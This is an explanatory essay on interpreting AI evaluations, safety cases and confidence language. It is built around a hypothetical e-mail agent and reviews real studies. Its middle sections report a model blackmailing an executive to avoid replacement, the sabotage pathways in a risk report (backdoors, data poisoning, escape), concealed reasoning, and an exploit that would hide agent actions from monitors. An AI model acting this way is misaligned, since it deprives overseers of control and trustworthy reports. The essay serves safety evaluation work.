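The planted errors come from ProtocolQA, part of a biology benchmark that several developers use. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the tests of eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the Epoch AI study cited in the first section. They doubt that planted errors resemble real ones, and note that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They rate the Virology Capabilities Test more highly. Its questions are about troubleshooting and often depend on practical knowledge. Expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on the questions in their own specialities.

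Ho and Berg conclude that a poor score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a good score is highly ambiguous. This is compatible with the earlier rule that a success is easier to interpret than a failure. A success shows that the model can do the measured task, which may be much easier than making a weapon. If a model fails the easier task despite good elicitation, it probably can't help much with the harder one.

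The tests also left out things that written questions cannot measure, such as manual skill and access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics somewhat exaggerate the importance of manual skill, but agree that only physical trials could settle this. Even a laboratory trial with novices, like the one described earlier, differs from a real attack. It can overstate the danger if it supplies equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and understate it if real attackers would have more time and determination than the participants.

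A careful report describes the task and the property separately: "The model found most of the errors we planted in published protocols. We did not test whether it helps a novice rescue a failed experiment."

### The parts of a transfer argument

The second inference, from test conditions to real use, needs a transfer argument, which gives reasons to think that a finding from one setting holds in another. Palia and colleagues ask for the components that are the same in both settings, those that differ, the mechanisms the differences affect, and the changes that would require a new test.

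A company might want to build an office assistant on a model that ignored nearly all the malicious instructions testers hid in its input.

- Same in both settings: the model.
- Different: the assistant can search company documents and send e-mail.
- Mechanisms affected: the documents may contain text that nobody has vetted, and an assistant that obeys a hidden instruction can now send a file to a stranger.
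- Reasons to test again: a new model version, a new tool or wider permissions.

The low failure rate therefore doesn't show that the assistant will keep documents confidential. Differences between the test and actual use can also reduce the risk. If access controls keep the assistant from reading confidential files, it may have nothing to disclose even if it obeys a hidden instruction.

The argument also needs evidence that the differences don't matter, or an estimate of how much they do. Saying that the settings are similar does not count as evidence. According to Reynolds, the evidence usually comes from sampling cases from the real setting, deliberately varying the feature testers are worried about, drawing on background knowledge of what tends to matter, or repeating the test on a new site, system or period.

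### Why sound steps may not make a sound chain

Most decisions rely on several such steps, often from studies by different people. Reynolds argues that every step can be well supported while the chain as a whole is not. For the steps to connect, each study's conclusion must match the next study's starting point in object, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period. Where they differ, someone has to supply evidence for the missing step.

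In one hypothetical case, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when testers supply the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in draft memos from an application that searches a legal database. These results don't establish that the reviewed memos are reliable, because the first study didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations. Both results could be true even if the application missed a controlling case on 20% of requests, leaving a fifth of the finished memos seriously wrong.

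Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a later study that found that tools from two large vendors produced hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

A chain can fail even when the studies match on all five points. Suppose two systems each draft 100 memos. The system with the lower benchmark score produces 50 defective memos, and the one with the higher score produces 10. Reviewers catch 54 of the 60, or 90%. Someone who applies that rate to the better system will expect one defective memo to get through. But the weaker system mostly invents citations, which reviewers easily spot, so they catch 49 of its 50 defective memos. The better system mostly leaves out cases, and reviewers catch only 5 of its 10, so five get through. The prediction was wrong because it used the average catch rate across both systems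 instead of the better system's own rate of 50%.

The lawyers could avoid the chain by testing finished memos from their own work. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the direct evidence takes the place of the benchmark without confirming it. In his invented results, 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses is defective after review, which puts the upper bound on the defect rate at 2.35%, under the 3% limit. For memos on reasonable notice, 18 of 200 are defective, or 9%, far over the limit. If the firm had combined both as "employment law", the results on the easier task would have made performance on the harder one look better than it was.

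He concedes that his approach lets an evaluator rescue a failed claim by narrowing its scope until it passes. Fixing the scope before the test makes this harder. Decision-makers can also ask whether the claim still covers the use they have in mind.

### Reading too much into a staged failure

Readers can just as easily apply an alarming result too broadly. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described an experiment in which 16 models each played an e-mail agent at a fictional company. The agent learned from messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In 96 of 100 runs, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the replacement.

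The exact 95% interval for that rate is 90% to 99%, but it applies only to this scenario, which the researchers designed to leave few alternatives. The messages implied that colleagues had failed to change the executive's mind, that the board was out of reach, and that his likely successors agreed with him. Rates also varied widely between models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail anyone under the original prompt, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

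To estimate how often a model would do this in use, one needs two numbers:

rate in use = share of uses in which such a situation arises × rate of blackmail in that situation

The experiment estimates how often Claude Opus 4 blackmails someone when it is in a position like this, but not how often real use puts it there. If one use in a thousand did, the model would blackmail someone about once in a thousand uses, and the rate would fall to about one in ten million if only one use in ten million did. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

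A month later, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at AISI, criticised this kind of work. It compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without checking how often such signs occurred by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed his own recordings, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the animal.

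Summerfield and colleagues argue that much scheming research relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has a weak theoretical basis, and describes its findings in exaggerated terms. They say the blackmail study shows that models can engage in blackmail but reveals relatively little about how prone they are to it or how common it would be. They also suggest a more mundane explanation for many alarming results, that a model with conflicting instructions wavers between them.

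Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* includes replies from the experimenters. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said that the team kept removing options until the harmful one looked best, but that the model could always have accepted its replacement. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had written that the team prominently disclosed the artificial set-up, and that researchers shouldn't necessarily be blamed for misreadings. Sören Mindermann, another author, said the criticisms apply more selectively than a quick reader might think. He also argued that the field needs fast exploration as well as rigorous experiments, because models change quickly.

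The critics are right that the study doesn't show how often models misbehave, and Anthropic never claimed to have measured this. Their complaint about controls fits this study less well. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, it saw no such misbehaviour. When it threatened models with replacement but gave them no goal to defend, some still misbehaved, which conflicting instructions don't easily explain. The models may still have been playing out a story whose details all pointed to blackmail. However, Claude misbehaved more when it described the situation as real than when it described it as a test, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

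Another of Anthropic's scenarios matters more for the e-mail firm. In it, a competitor asks the agent for confidential blueprints, and some models send them. The firm has good reason to test for this, because it is a wrongful disclosure by an agent that needs nobody's approval, but the experiment doesn't give the firm a rate to put in its forecast.

### What 600 simulated tasks leave uncovered

Suppose the firm's test log shows that the testers wrote all 60 templates themselves, in English, and that the agent worked in a simulated mailbox with 50 contacts and the outgoing-mail filter switched off. The test then leaves these things uncovered:

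- Real work. The 600 tasks are not a sample of the 200,000 that the agent will do in a quarter, so the upper bound does not cover kinds of request that the testers never thought of.
- Other languages. If 15% of real tasks are in other languages, that is 30,000 a quarter. A disclosure rate of 1 in 3,000 in those tasks alone would use up the firm's whole allowance of 10.
- The real address book, where several people may have the same name.
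- Long threads. Each simulated task started with an empty history, whereas real threads accumulate names and attachments.
- Hostile messages, including hidden instructions and requests from competitors.
- Later versions of the agent, or the same version with new tools or permissions.

The filter is the one known difference that works in the firm's favour. If the firm switches it on in real use and changes nothing else, the filter can only stop disclosures. For the other differences, the firm has no argument yet that its test results transfer to real use. Direct evidence could replace much of that argument. Employees currently approve every message, so the firm has drafts from real tasks. Scoring a random sample of them would cover the real address book, long threads and other languages in their actual proportions.

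Until it does that, its scope line should read:

"This finding applies to version 3.2 of the agent with the tools, permissions and settings it had on 2 November 2026, with the outgoing-mail filter off and no employee approval. We tested the agent from 2 to 6 November on 600 simulated tasks that our own testers wrote in English, with 50 contacts, no earlier messages and no attackers. We have not shown that the finding holds for real tasks, other languages, long threads, hostile messages or later versions."

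## Combining several partial findings into one judgement

No single test would fill all the gaps in that scope line. The e-mail firm needs evidence about the agent, about its own scorer and about how real tasks differ from simulated ones, and it needs someone to combine that evidence. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power do this with safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that uses evidence and a structured argument to explain why a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also requires the argument to be defensible, so it should hold up when a reader looks for flaws in it.

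### What goes into a safety case

The writer of a safety case starts with a top claim and breaks it into sub-claims that together imply it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a published template whose top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Its two sub-claims are that the system would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. The writer keeps dividing the claims until each is small enough for evidence to support it directly. The writer also lists, beside each claim, the doubts that could defeat it, which safety engineers call defeaters.

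That template is for arguing that the system is unable to cause the harm. A safety case can also rest on something that would stop a capable system from causing harm, or on reasons to trust the system not to. The e-mail firm can't argue that its agent is unable to cause harm, because any agent that can send e-mail can send it to the wrong person. The firm has to argue that the agent is trustworthy enough, perhaps with the outgoing-mail filter as an added safeguard.

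The firm's top claim is still that the agent will make a wrongful disclosure in at most 1 in 20,000 tasks next quarter. Its safety case would look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence so far | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| In simulated tasks, the rate is at most 1 in 20,000. | No disclosure found in 600 tasks | The result is compatible with a rate 100 times as high. |
| The checks would have caught a disclosure. | The scorer caught 36 of 60 planted ones. | It misses four in ten. |
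| The agent behaves in use as it did in the test. | None | It may have recognised the simulated mailbox. |
| Real tasks are no riskier than simulated ones. | None | Other languages, long threads, hostile messages |
| Next quarter's agent will be the one the firm tested. | A record of the version and its permissions | The supplier may update it. |

This case fails because two rows have no evidence, and readers can see which ones. A summary saying that "extensive testing found no disclosures" would have hidden those gaps.

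### Carrying confidence up to the top claim

Barrett and colleagues assess their case with Assurance 2.0, a method described by Bloomfield and Rushby. The assessor first checks that the sub-claims, if true, establish the top claim. People then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. Barrett and colleagues want some of these people to be outsiders explicitly tasked with finding flaws. The developer can remove a doubt by refuting it or by changing the system or the argument. Any remaining doubt counts as residual risk. Finally, the assessor can estimate the probability that each lowest-level part of the case is true and combine these estimates into a probability for the top claim.

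When every part of a case has to hold, an assessor can combine the findings in two ways. The product method multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the doubts are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives the worst case however the doubts are related. If a case has seven parts and the assessor is 95% sure of each, the product method gives about 70% and the sum-of-doubts method gives 65%.

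Barrett and colleagues found that, under both methods, 95% overall confidence in a seven-component fragment of the cyber case required 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that anyone can reach such levels for judgements about uncertain future events. A full safety case with 50 components would need about 99.9% confidence in each to reach the same overall level.

A developer can raise overall confidence in a claim by finding several separate arguments for it. If either of two arguments would be enough, and each is 90% likely to be sound, the probability that at least one is sound is 99%, provided they would fail for different reasons. If both could fail only because the same assumption is wrong, the probability is still 90%. In a chain of reasoning, where every step must hold, a shared assumption makes the conclusion more likely to hold than it would be if the steps could fail independently.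 If seven steps are each 95% likely to hold, and could fail only if one shared assumption is wrong, the whole chain is 95% likely to hold. Multiplying the seven probabilities would give 70%, which is far too low.

Another way to gain confidence is to claim less. Barrett and colleagues contrast a claim of "no cyber risk" with the weaker claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage. The e-mail firm could likewise claim only that its agent's rate is below 1 in 200.

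### Two clean results and one scorer

The test alone is not enough even for that weaker case, because the firm requires a likelihood ratio of 0.1 or less. With a scorer that catches only 60% of disclosures, the clean run has a ratio of 0.17 against an agent with a disclosure rate of 1 in 200.

Suppose the 24 planted disclosures that the scorer missed were all in attachments. Two employees therefore open by hand every attachment the agent sent in the 600 tasks, and find nothing that went to the wrong person. If 40% of an unsafe agent's disclosures are in attachments, it makes one attachment disclosure in every 500 tasks, so it has a 30% chance of making none in 600. An acceptable agent has a 99% chance of making none. The manual search therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.3, which is also too weak on its own.

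The general rule for combining two results is:

ratio for both = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

If the tasks are independent, the scorer's clean result outside the attachments is evidence about their contents only through what it suggests about the agent's overall rate. The firm can therefore multiply 0.17 by 0.3, which gives 0.05 and meets the requirement. With even prior odds, the probability that the agent is unsafe falls from 14% after the test alone to 5%.

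Now suppose that, to save time, the two employees opened only the attachments that the scorer rated as suspicious. The scorer is bad at attachments, so it would have missed the ones they needed to see. Their search adds almost nothing, so its ratio given the first result is close to 1. The total stays near 0.17, and the firm misses its requirement. In both cases, the summary would list one clean automatic test and one clean manual search, so a reader can't tell 0.05 from 0.17 without knowing how the employees chose what to open.

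Two sources can share more than a scorer. Both of these use the same 60 templates, and if variants of a template have a correlation of 0.1, the combined ratio is 0.12 even when the employees open everything. Both would also be clean if the agent recognised the simulated mailbox and behaved better in it. A better second source would be 240 randomly chosen drafts from real work, read without the scorer, because they share neither the templates nor the mailbox. If none contained a disclosure, they would also give a ratio of about 0.3.

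### Are such numbers false precision?

The firm's ratios come from counts and stated assumptions, but in many safety cases someone has to pick a probability for a statement like "the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" with no record of similar cases. Multiplying seven such guesses and reporting "69.8%" makes the result look like a measurement.

Barrett and colleagues concede that credible numbers are very hard to get. They propose a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert estimates, in which language models play the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect but doesn't make them accurate. Models with similar training may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

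But the problem remains when the numbers are left out. If an argument has seven steps and each is called "very likely", readers may assume the conclusion is very likely too, and the wording won't show them that it may be little better than a coin toss. Barrett and colleagues also found that making estimates improves a safety case even when the estimates are poor, because it shows which doubts matter most. They suggest choosing which doubt to tackle next by considering how much it affects confidence and the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be justified, and how much effort it would take to resolve.

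If an assessor gives each of seven independent parts of a claim a 90% to 99% chance of being true, multiplying them gives a 48% to 93% chance that all seven are true. That range is too wide to publish as an estimate, but the calculation is still useful because it rules out calling the claim established. It can't settle a decision that depends on small differences, because hardly anyone can tell whether they are 98% or 99.3% sure of a part, and over seven parts that is the difference between 87% and 95%.

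### Anthropic's sabotage report and METR's review

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 illustrates these problems. Sabotage here means autonomous misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out Anthropic's argument and grades its parts.

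Anthropic considered nine pathways by which sabotage could prepare the ground for a catastrophe:

1. doing deliberately poor work across safety research
2. sabotaging particular safety projects
3. hiding backdoors in code for later misaligned models to use
4. poisoning the training data of future models
5. leaking information to damage the developer
6. escaping and operating independently
7. running inside the company without authorisation for a long time
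8. sabotaging research at other AI developers
9. sabotaging decisions in major governments

For each pathway, it named the factors that reduce the risk and estimated their strength. The risks add up, so a low figure for each pathway doesn't guarantee a low total. Nine independent pathways with a 1% risk each would give a total risk of almost 9%. METR accepted that the nine assessments together supported the conclusion that the overall risk was low.

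Anthropic also made three general claims that count against sabotage by any route. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to. And it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion, all nine pathway assessments and the claim about complex tasks. It mostly agreed with the other two general claims. It objected that the argument as a whole left the weight of each source of evidence unclear. For the claim about complex tasks, Anthropic relied on evaluation results, informal early tests and the model's continuity with earlier models, without explaining how much each mattered. It also cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get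 around its safety training), which METR considered barely any evidence about complex tasks.

METR classed the unclear weighting of the three sources as a minor issue because it was very unlikely to change the conclusion. It matters more to someone who later has to decide whether the conclusion still stands. If a new test contradicts one of the sources, that person needs to know whether the conclusion depended on that source.

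The three general claims were also less separate than they look. Several results under different headings depended on the model's reasoning being readable, just as several had depended on the firm's scorer. METR thought that Opus 4 might have learned in training to keep misaligned goals out of its written reasoning, and that it might recognise a test without reasoning about it in words. Either would weaken the alignment assessment behind the claim about dangerous goals, and the first would also weaken the monitoring that Anthropic relied on to notice bad behaviour.

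Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on this written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to conceal things. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outside reviewer who had accepted the first answer would have given too much credit to several parts of the case at once.

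METR still judged the risk low, largely because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. METR's version of the argument therefore depends largely on what the model can't do, and that support weakens as models improve. METR recommended finding ways to set upper bounds on the capabilities of models that can do tasks that take tens or hundreds of hours.

### Marking what the conclusion depends on

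METR asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it had come out differently or proved wrong. A team can find this evidence by removing each source in turn and checking whether the decision changes.

The e-mail firm has assigned a ratio of 0.17 to the scorer's clean run and 0.3 to the full search of attachments. Suppose it also has a good safety score from the agent's developer and assigns that a ratio of 0.9, because most unsafe agents would score well too. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 0.046.

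| Source deleted | Remaining ratio | Requirement of 0.1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer's clean run | 0.27 | missed | critical |
| Search of attachments | 0.15 | missed | critical |
| Developer's safety score | 0.05 | met | supporting |

Deleting a source also means deleting everything that relied on it. If the employees had let the scorer choose the attachments, discrediting the scorer would remove both critical sources and leave the firm with 0.9.

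### When sources conflict

Suppose the firm reads 240 real drafts and finds one wrongful disclosure, which an employee had caught before it went out. If the firm combined these drafts with the 600 simulated tasks and reported one disclosure in 840 tasks, readers couldn't tell that the disclosure occurred in real work and that the simulation produced none.

A better report gives both results and discusses whether they measure the same thing. If they do, the disclosure outweighs the two clean results. An unsafe agent with a rate of 1 in 200 has a 36% chance of making exactly one disclosure in 240 tasks, and an acceptable agent has a 1.2% chance, a ratio of about 31. Multiplying this by 0.05 for the two clean results gives about 1.6, so the probability that the agent is unsafe rises from 5% to 61%. If they don't measure the same thing, because real drafts contain traps that the templates lack,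 the clean results are weak evidence about real work and the firm should rely on the drafts. The firm may not know which explanation is right, but neither supports dropping approval.

Reviewers can also accept the same finding but disagree about what it shows. During training, Opus 4 gradually stopped exploiting flaws in its tasks, as far as Anthropic could detect, and mentions of such exploits in its reasoning declined at the same rate. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model wasn't learning to hide the exploits, reasoning that mentions would have declined faster if it were. METR replied that it wasn't obvious what rates to expect from a model learning concealment. In terms of likelihood ratios, they disagreed about how probable the finding would be if the model were unsafe.

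### Recording disagreement among reviewers

METR labelled each disagreement by subject (the reasoning or the information provided) and by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the key conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty to a claim, but the conclusion still holds. A critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion. The published review lists nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. An earlier version listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and Anthropic then addressed some of them.

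These labels let a reviewer accept a conclusion without appearing to endorse every step. They also keep a long list of small complaints from looking worse than one fatal flaw. The e-mail firm could record a disagreement in the same way:

"Our statistician thinks variants of a template tend to behave alike, with a correlation of about 0.1. The project team treats them as independent. Under the statistician's assumption, the combined ratio is 0.12, above our limit of 0.1, so this disagreement is critical. A clean run on 60 new templates, checked in the same way, would bring the ratio below the limit under either assumption."

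Averaging the two positions would have produced a ratio of about 0.09 and a release that the statistician thinks the evidence doesn't justify.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Safety cases usually concern deployment, but a model can do damage while its developer is still training it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't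 cover internal or external deployment, according to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The documentation has to address how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must answer the report. Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect immediately. The dissenter's risk estimate is particularly useful because leaders can see how far apart the two estimates are before the teams settle on one.

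Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* but doubted that following all of them would make a sufficient case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about listing risks one by one, because a case built on a list can't account for a risk that nobody listed, even if every listed part has a high probability. He would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all.

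OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and used several layers of protection, so that others could help if one failed. Layers, like separate arguments for one claim, help most when they fail for different reasons. In a pilot review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. An agent good enough at exploiting software to leave its sandbox might use the same skill against the monitor, causing both layers to fail together. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

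OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, strong tests do not bring out subversion, models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If such reasoning would not be detectable, finding no subversion in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence. Apollo should therefore publish its confidence in the detectability claim beside the other results. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

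## Saying how confident you are

After the test and the full search of attachments, the e-mail firm estimated a 5% chance that its agent is unsafe. A manager who hears only that figure can't tell whether it comes from years of records or a week of simulated tasks. She needs to know both how likely the agent is to be unsafe and how good the evidence for that estimate is, but reports on AI systems often don't distinguish between the two.

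### How probable, and how well supported

One pair of sentences is enough to keep them apart:

"We think there is about a 5% chance that the agent is unsafe. The evidence for that figure is weak because it all comes from simulated tasks."

A manager can judge from the quality of the evidence how easily the probability could change. Suppose one team has seen 1 failure in 20 trials and another has seen 50 in 1,000. Both estimate a failure rate of 5%. If the next trial fails, the first team's estimate rises to 9.5% (2 in 21), while the second team's rises only to 5.1%. More testing is therefore much more useful to the first team than to the second.

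A low probability can rest on weak evidence when the event is rare. You can be almost sure that your neighbour isn't a spy without investigating him, because so few people are spies. Without such a background rate, an extreme probability needs good evidence. The National Intelligence University (2024), which teaches American intelligence analysts, gives an example with two invented countries. It says an analyst could plausibly write, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but that it would be nonsensical to write, with low confidence, that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade. Calling a new kind of AI system "almost certainly safe, with low confidence" is just as odd, because such a system has no long record to show that harm is rare.

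### Words for probability

Two large organisations have tied words like "likely" to numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises climate research for governments. Its working groups used to express uncertainty in different ways, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), so the panel agreed on common rules. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out these rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives analysts seven probability bands in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203.

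| Word (climate panel / US intelligence, where they differ) | Climate panel | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

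Climate scientists use "unlikely" for a chance of at most one in three, while intelligence analysts use it for a chance of at least one in five. The climate panel's probability ranges overlap, so an event that is "very likely" is also "likely". The intelligence ranges meet without overlapping, so an analyst who writes "likely" also tells the reader that "very likely" would be too strong.

Neither scale can distinguish between the low rates that matter most in AI evaluation. The e-mail firm's limit is 1 disclosure in 20,000 tasks, and a rate 100 times as high is 0.5%. The climate panel's scale would call a disclosure in any one task "exceptionally unlikely" at either rate, and the intelligence scale doesn't go below 1%. Evaluators therefore have to give such low rates as numbers. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer numbers anyway when there is enough information for a range or a full distribution.

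They also warn authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. We say a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads because we know how coins behave, but a team that has never tested its model for a dangerous skill has no grounds for putting the chance that the model has it at 50% or any other figure.

### Words for the quality of the evidence

In statistics, "confidence" refers to figures such as the 95% attached to an upper bound. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and doctors also use the word for the quality of the evidence behind a judgement, which the 95% does not measure.

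The climate panel uses five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Several independent, consistent lines of good evidence usually count as robust. There is no fixed formula for combining the two ratings, so authors must write a "traceable account" of how they reached the level. They should report findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and explain why they are reporting them. As a rule, they should give a likelihood for an event only if their confidence is high or very high.

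ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because senior readers had complained that such sentences confused them. But as the National Intelligence University points out, ICD 203 did not define the confidence levels. The agencies mostly agreed on high, moderate and low, but disagreed about how to choose between them. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Most products seem to have ended up at "moderate", as one would expect when the levels have no shared definition.

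Decades earlier, in 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency had tried something more precise. It printed percentages for the probability that a judgement was valid and letters for its analysts' confidence in the source material, but later discontinued the pilot. The October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction stated confidence levels without explaining them, and its analysis proved to be flawed.

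Medicine has the most detailed rules. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, use a system called GRADE to rate how certain they are of an estimate. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain it in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*. There are four levels, given here in shortened form from a dental review protocol, *Screening for periodontal diseases by non-dental health professionals*:

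- High: the true effect lies close to the estimate.
- Moderate: the true effect is probably close to the estimate but may be substantially different.
- Low: the true effect may be substantially different.
- Very low: the true effect is probably substantially different.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then look for five reasons to lower the rating:

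1. risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the study
2. inconsistency between studies
3. indirectness, when the people, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those in question
4. imprecision, as when there are few events or a wide interval
5. publication bias, when some results never appear

A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two, up to three levels in total. A large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, or biases that would have hidden the effect can raise the rating.

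In one of their examples, the reviewers ask whether probiotics prevent diarrhoea in children who take antibiotics. For children under five, seven studies with 1,474 participants suggest that probiotics reduce the rate of diarrhoea from 22.3% to 8.9%. The evidence is rated moderate because of the risk of bias, so the summary is that probiotics "probably" decrease diarrhoea. For older children, the estimated reduction is smaller, the interval includes no effect, and the rating is low, so the summary is that probiotics "may" decrease it. Both summaries are clear, but "probably" describes the evidence here, and an intelligence analyst would be wrong to read it as a 55–80% chance.

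### What AI evaluators can borrow

GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating fit AI evaluation well. A scorer that misses failures creates a risk of bias, simulated tasks are indirect evidence about real ones, and a developer that publishes only its better results creates publication bias. GRADE's list has no separate entry for a subject that may recognise the test, which drugs don't do, and AI evaluators should add one. The agencies that weigh the potential for deception already do something similar.

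GRADE's starting levels fit less well. The e-mail firm's best evidence would be a random sample of the agent's drafts from real work. Under the traditional rule, that evidence would start at low because it doesn't come from a randomised trial, even though it answers the firm's question directly. Starting trials at high makes sense when the question is whether a treatment caused a change, but the firm wants to know how often something happens.

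The rating should also belong to a claim rather than to a test. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* recommends thinking of certainty as the certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a stated threshold, or within a stated range. The firm can therefore give its 600 tasks one rating for a modest claim and another for the claim it needs, starting from high in both cases:

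| Reason to lower the rating | Fewer than 1 disclosure in 200 simulated tasks | At most 1 disclosure in 20,000 real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | No change: the hand search covered the attachments, where the scorer was weak | No change, for the same reason |
| Indirectness | No change: the claim is about simulated tasks | Two levels: no real mailbox, other languages, long threads or hostile messages |
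| Imprecision | One level: the upper bound reaches 0.7% if variants of a template behave alike | One level: the upper bound is at least 100 times the limit |
| Rating | Moderate | Very low |

The firm ran one test and reported it in full, so it deducts nothing for inconsistency or publication bias.

Evaluators can borrow the traceable account from the climate panel, along with a simple precaution for meetings. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each member of a team write down an estimate before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They also warn that people stick too closely to earlier versions of an estimate. This is a concern for developers who issue a new report every few weeks and start each one from the last report's conclusion.

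Agreement between teams is weaker evidence in AI evaluation than in climate science, where many groups work independently. Three teams that run the same benchmark on the same model will agree even if the benchmark is bad.

Evaluators should give a likelihood even when their confidence is low, unlike the panel, which gives one only when confidence is high. Someone who has to decide next week whether to release a model will make up a probability if the evaluators don't supply one. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. That rule is better for a release decision, as long as the reader also learns how poor the evidence is.

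### How people read the words

A defined scale helps only if readers apply its definitions. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested how 25 samples of lay readers, in 24 countries and 17 languages, understood the climate panel's probability terms. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. For example, they read "very likely" as less likely than the panel meant. Their readings came closer to the official meanings when the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term. The pattern was much the same in every sample.

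Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) found something similar for ICD 203 in *Verbal probabilities*, an online experiment with 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official bands 32% of the time on average when they had no guide to the numbers, and 66% of the time when the range followed each word in brackets, which still left a third of the readings wrong. A table readers could click on, or numbers that appeared when they hovered over a word, did not help substantially. An AI developer that defines "very low" on page 22 of a risk report should therefore not expect readers of page 2 to know what it means.

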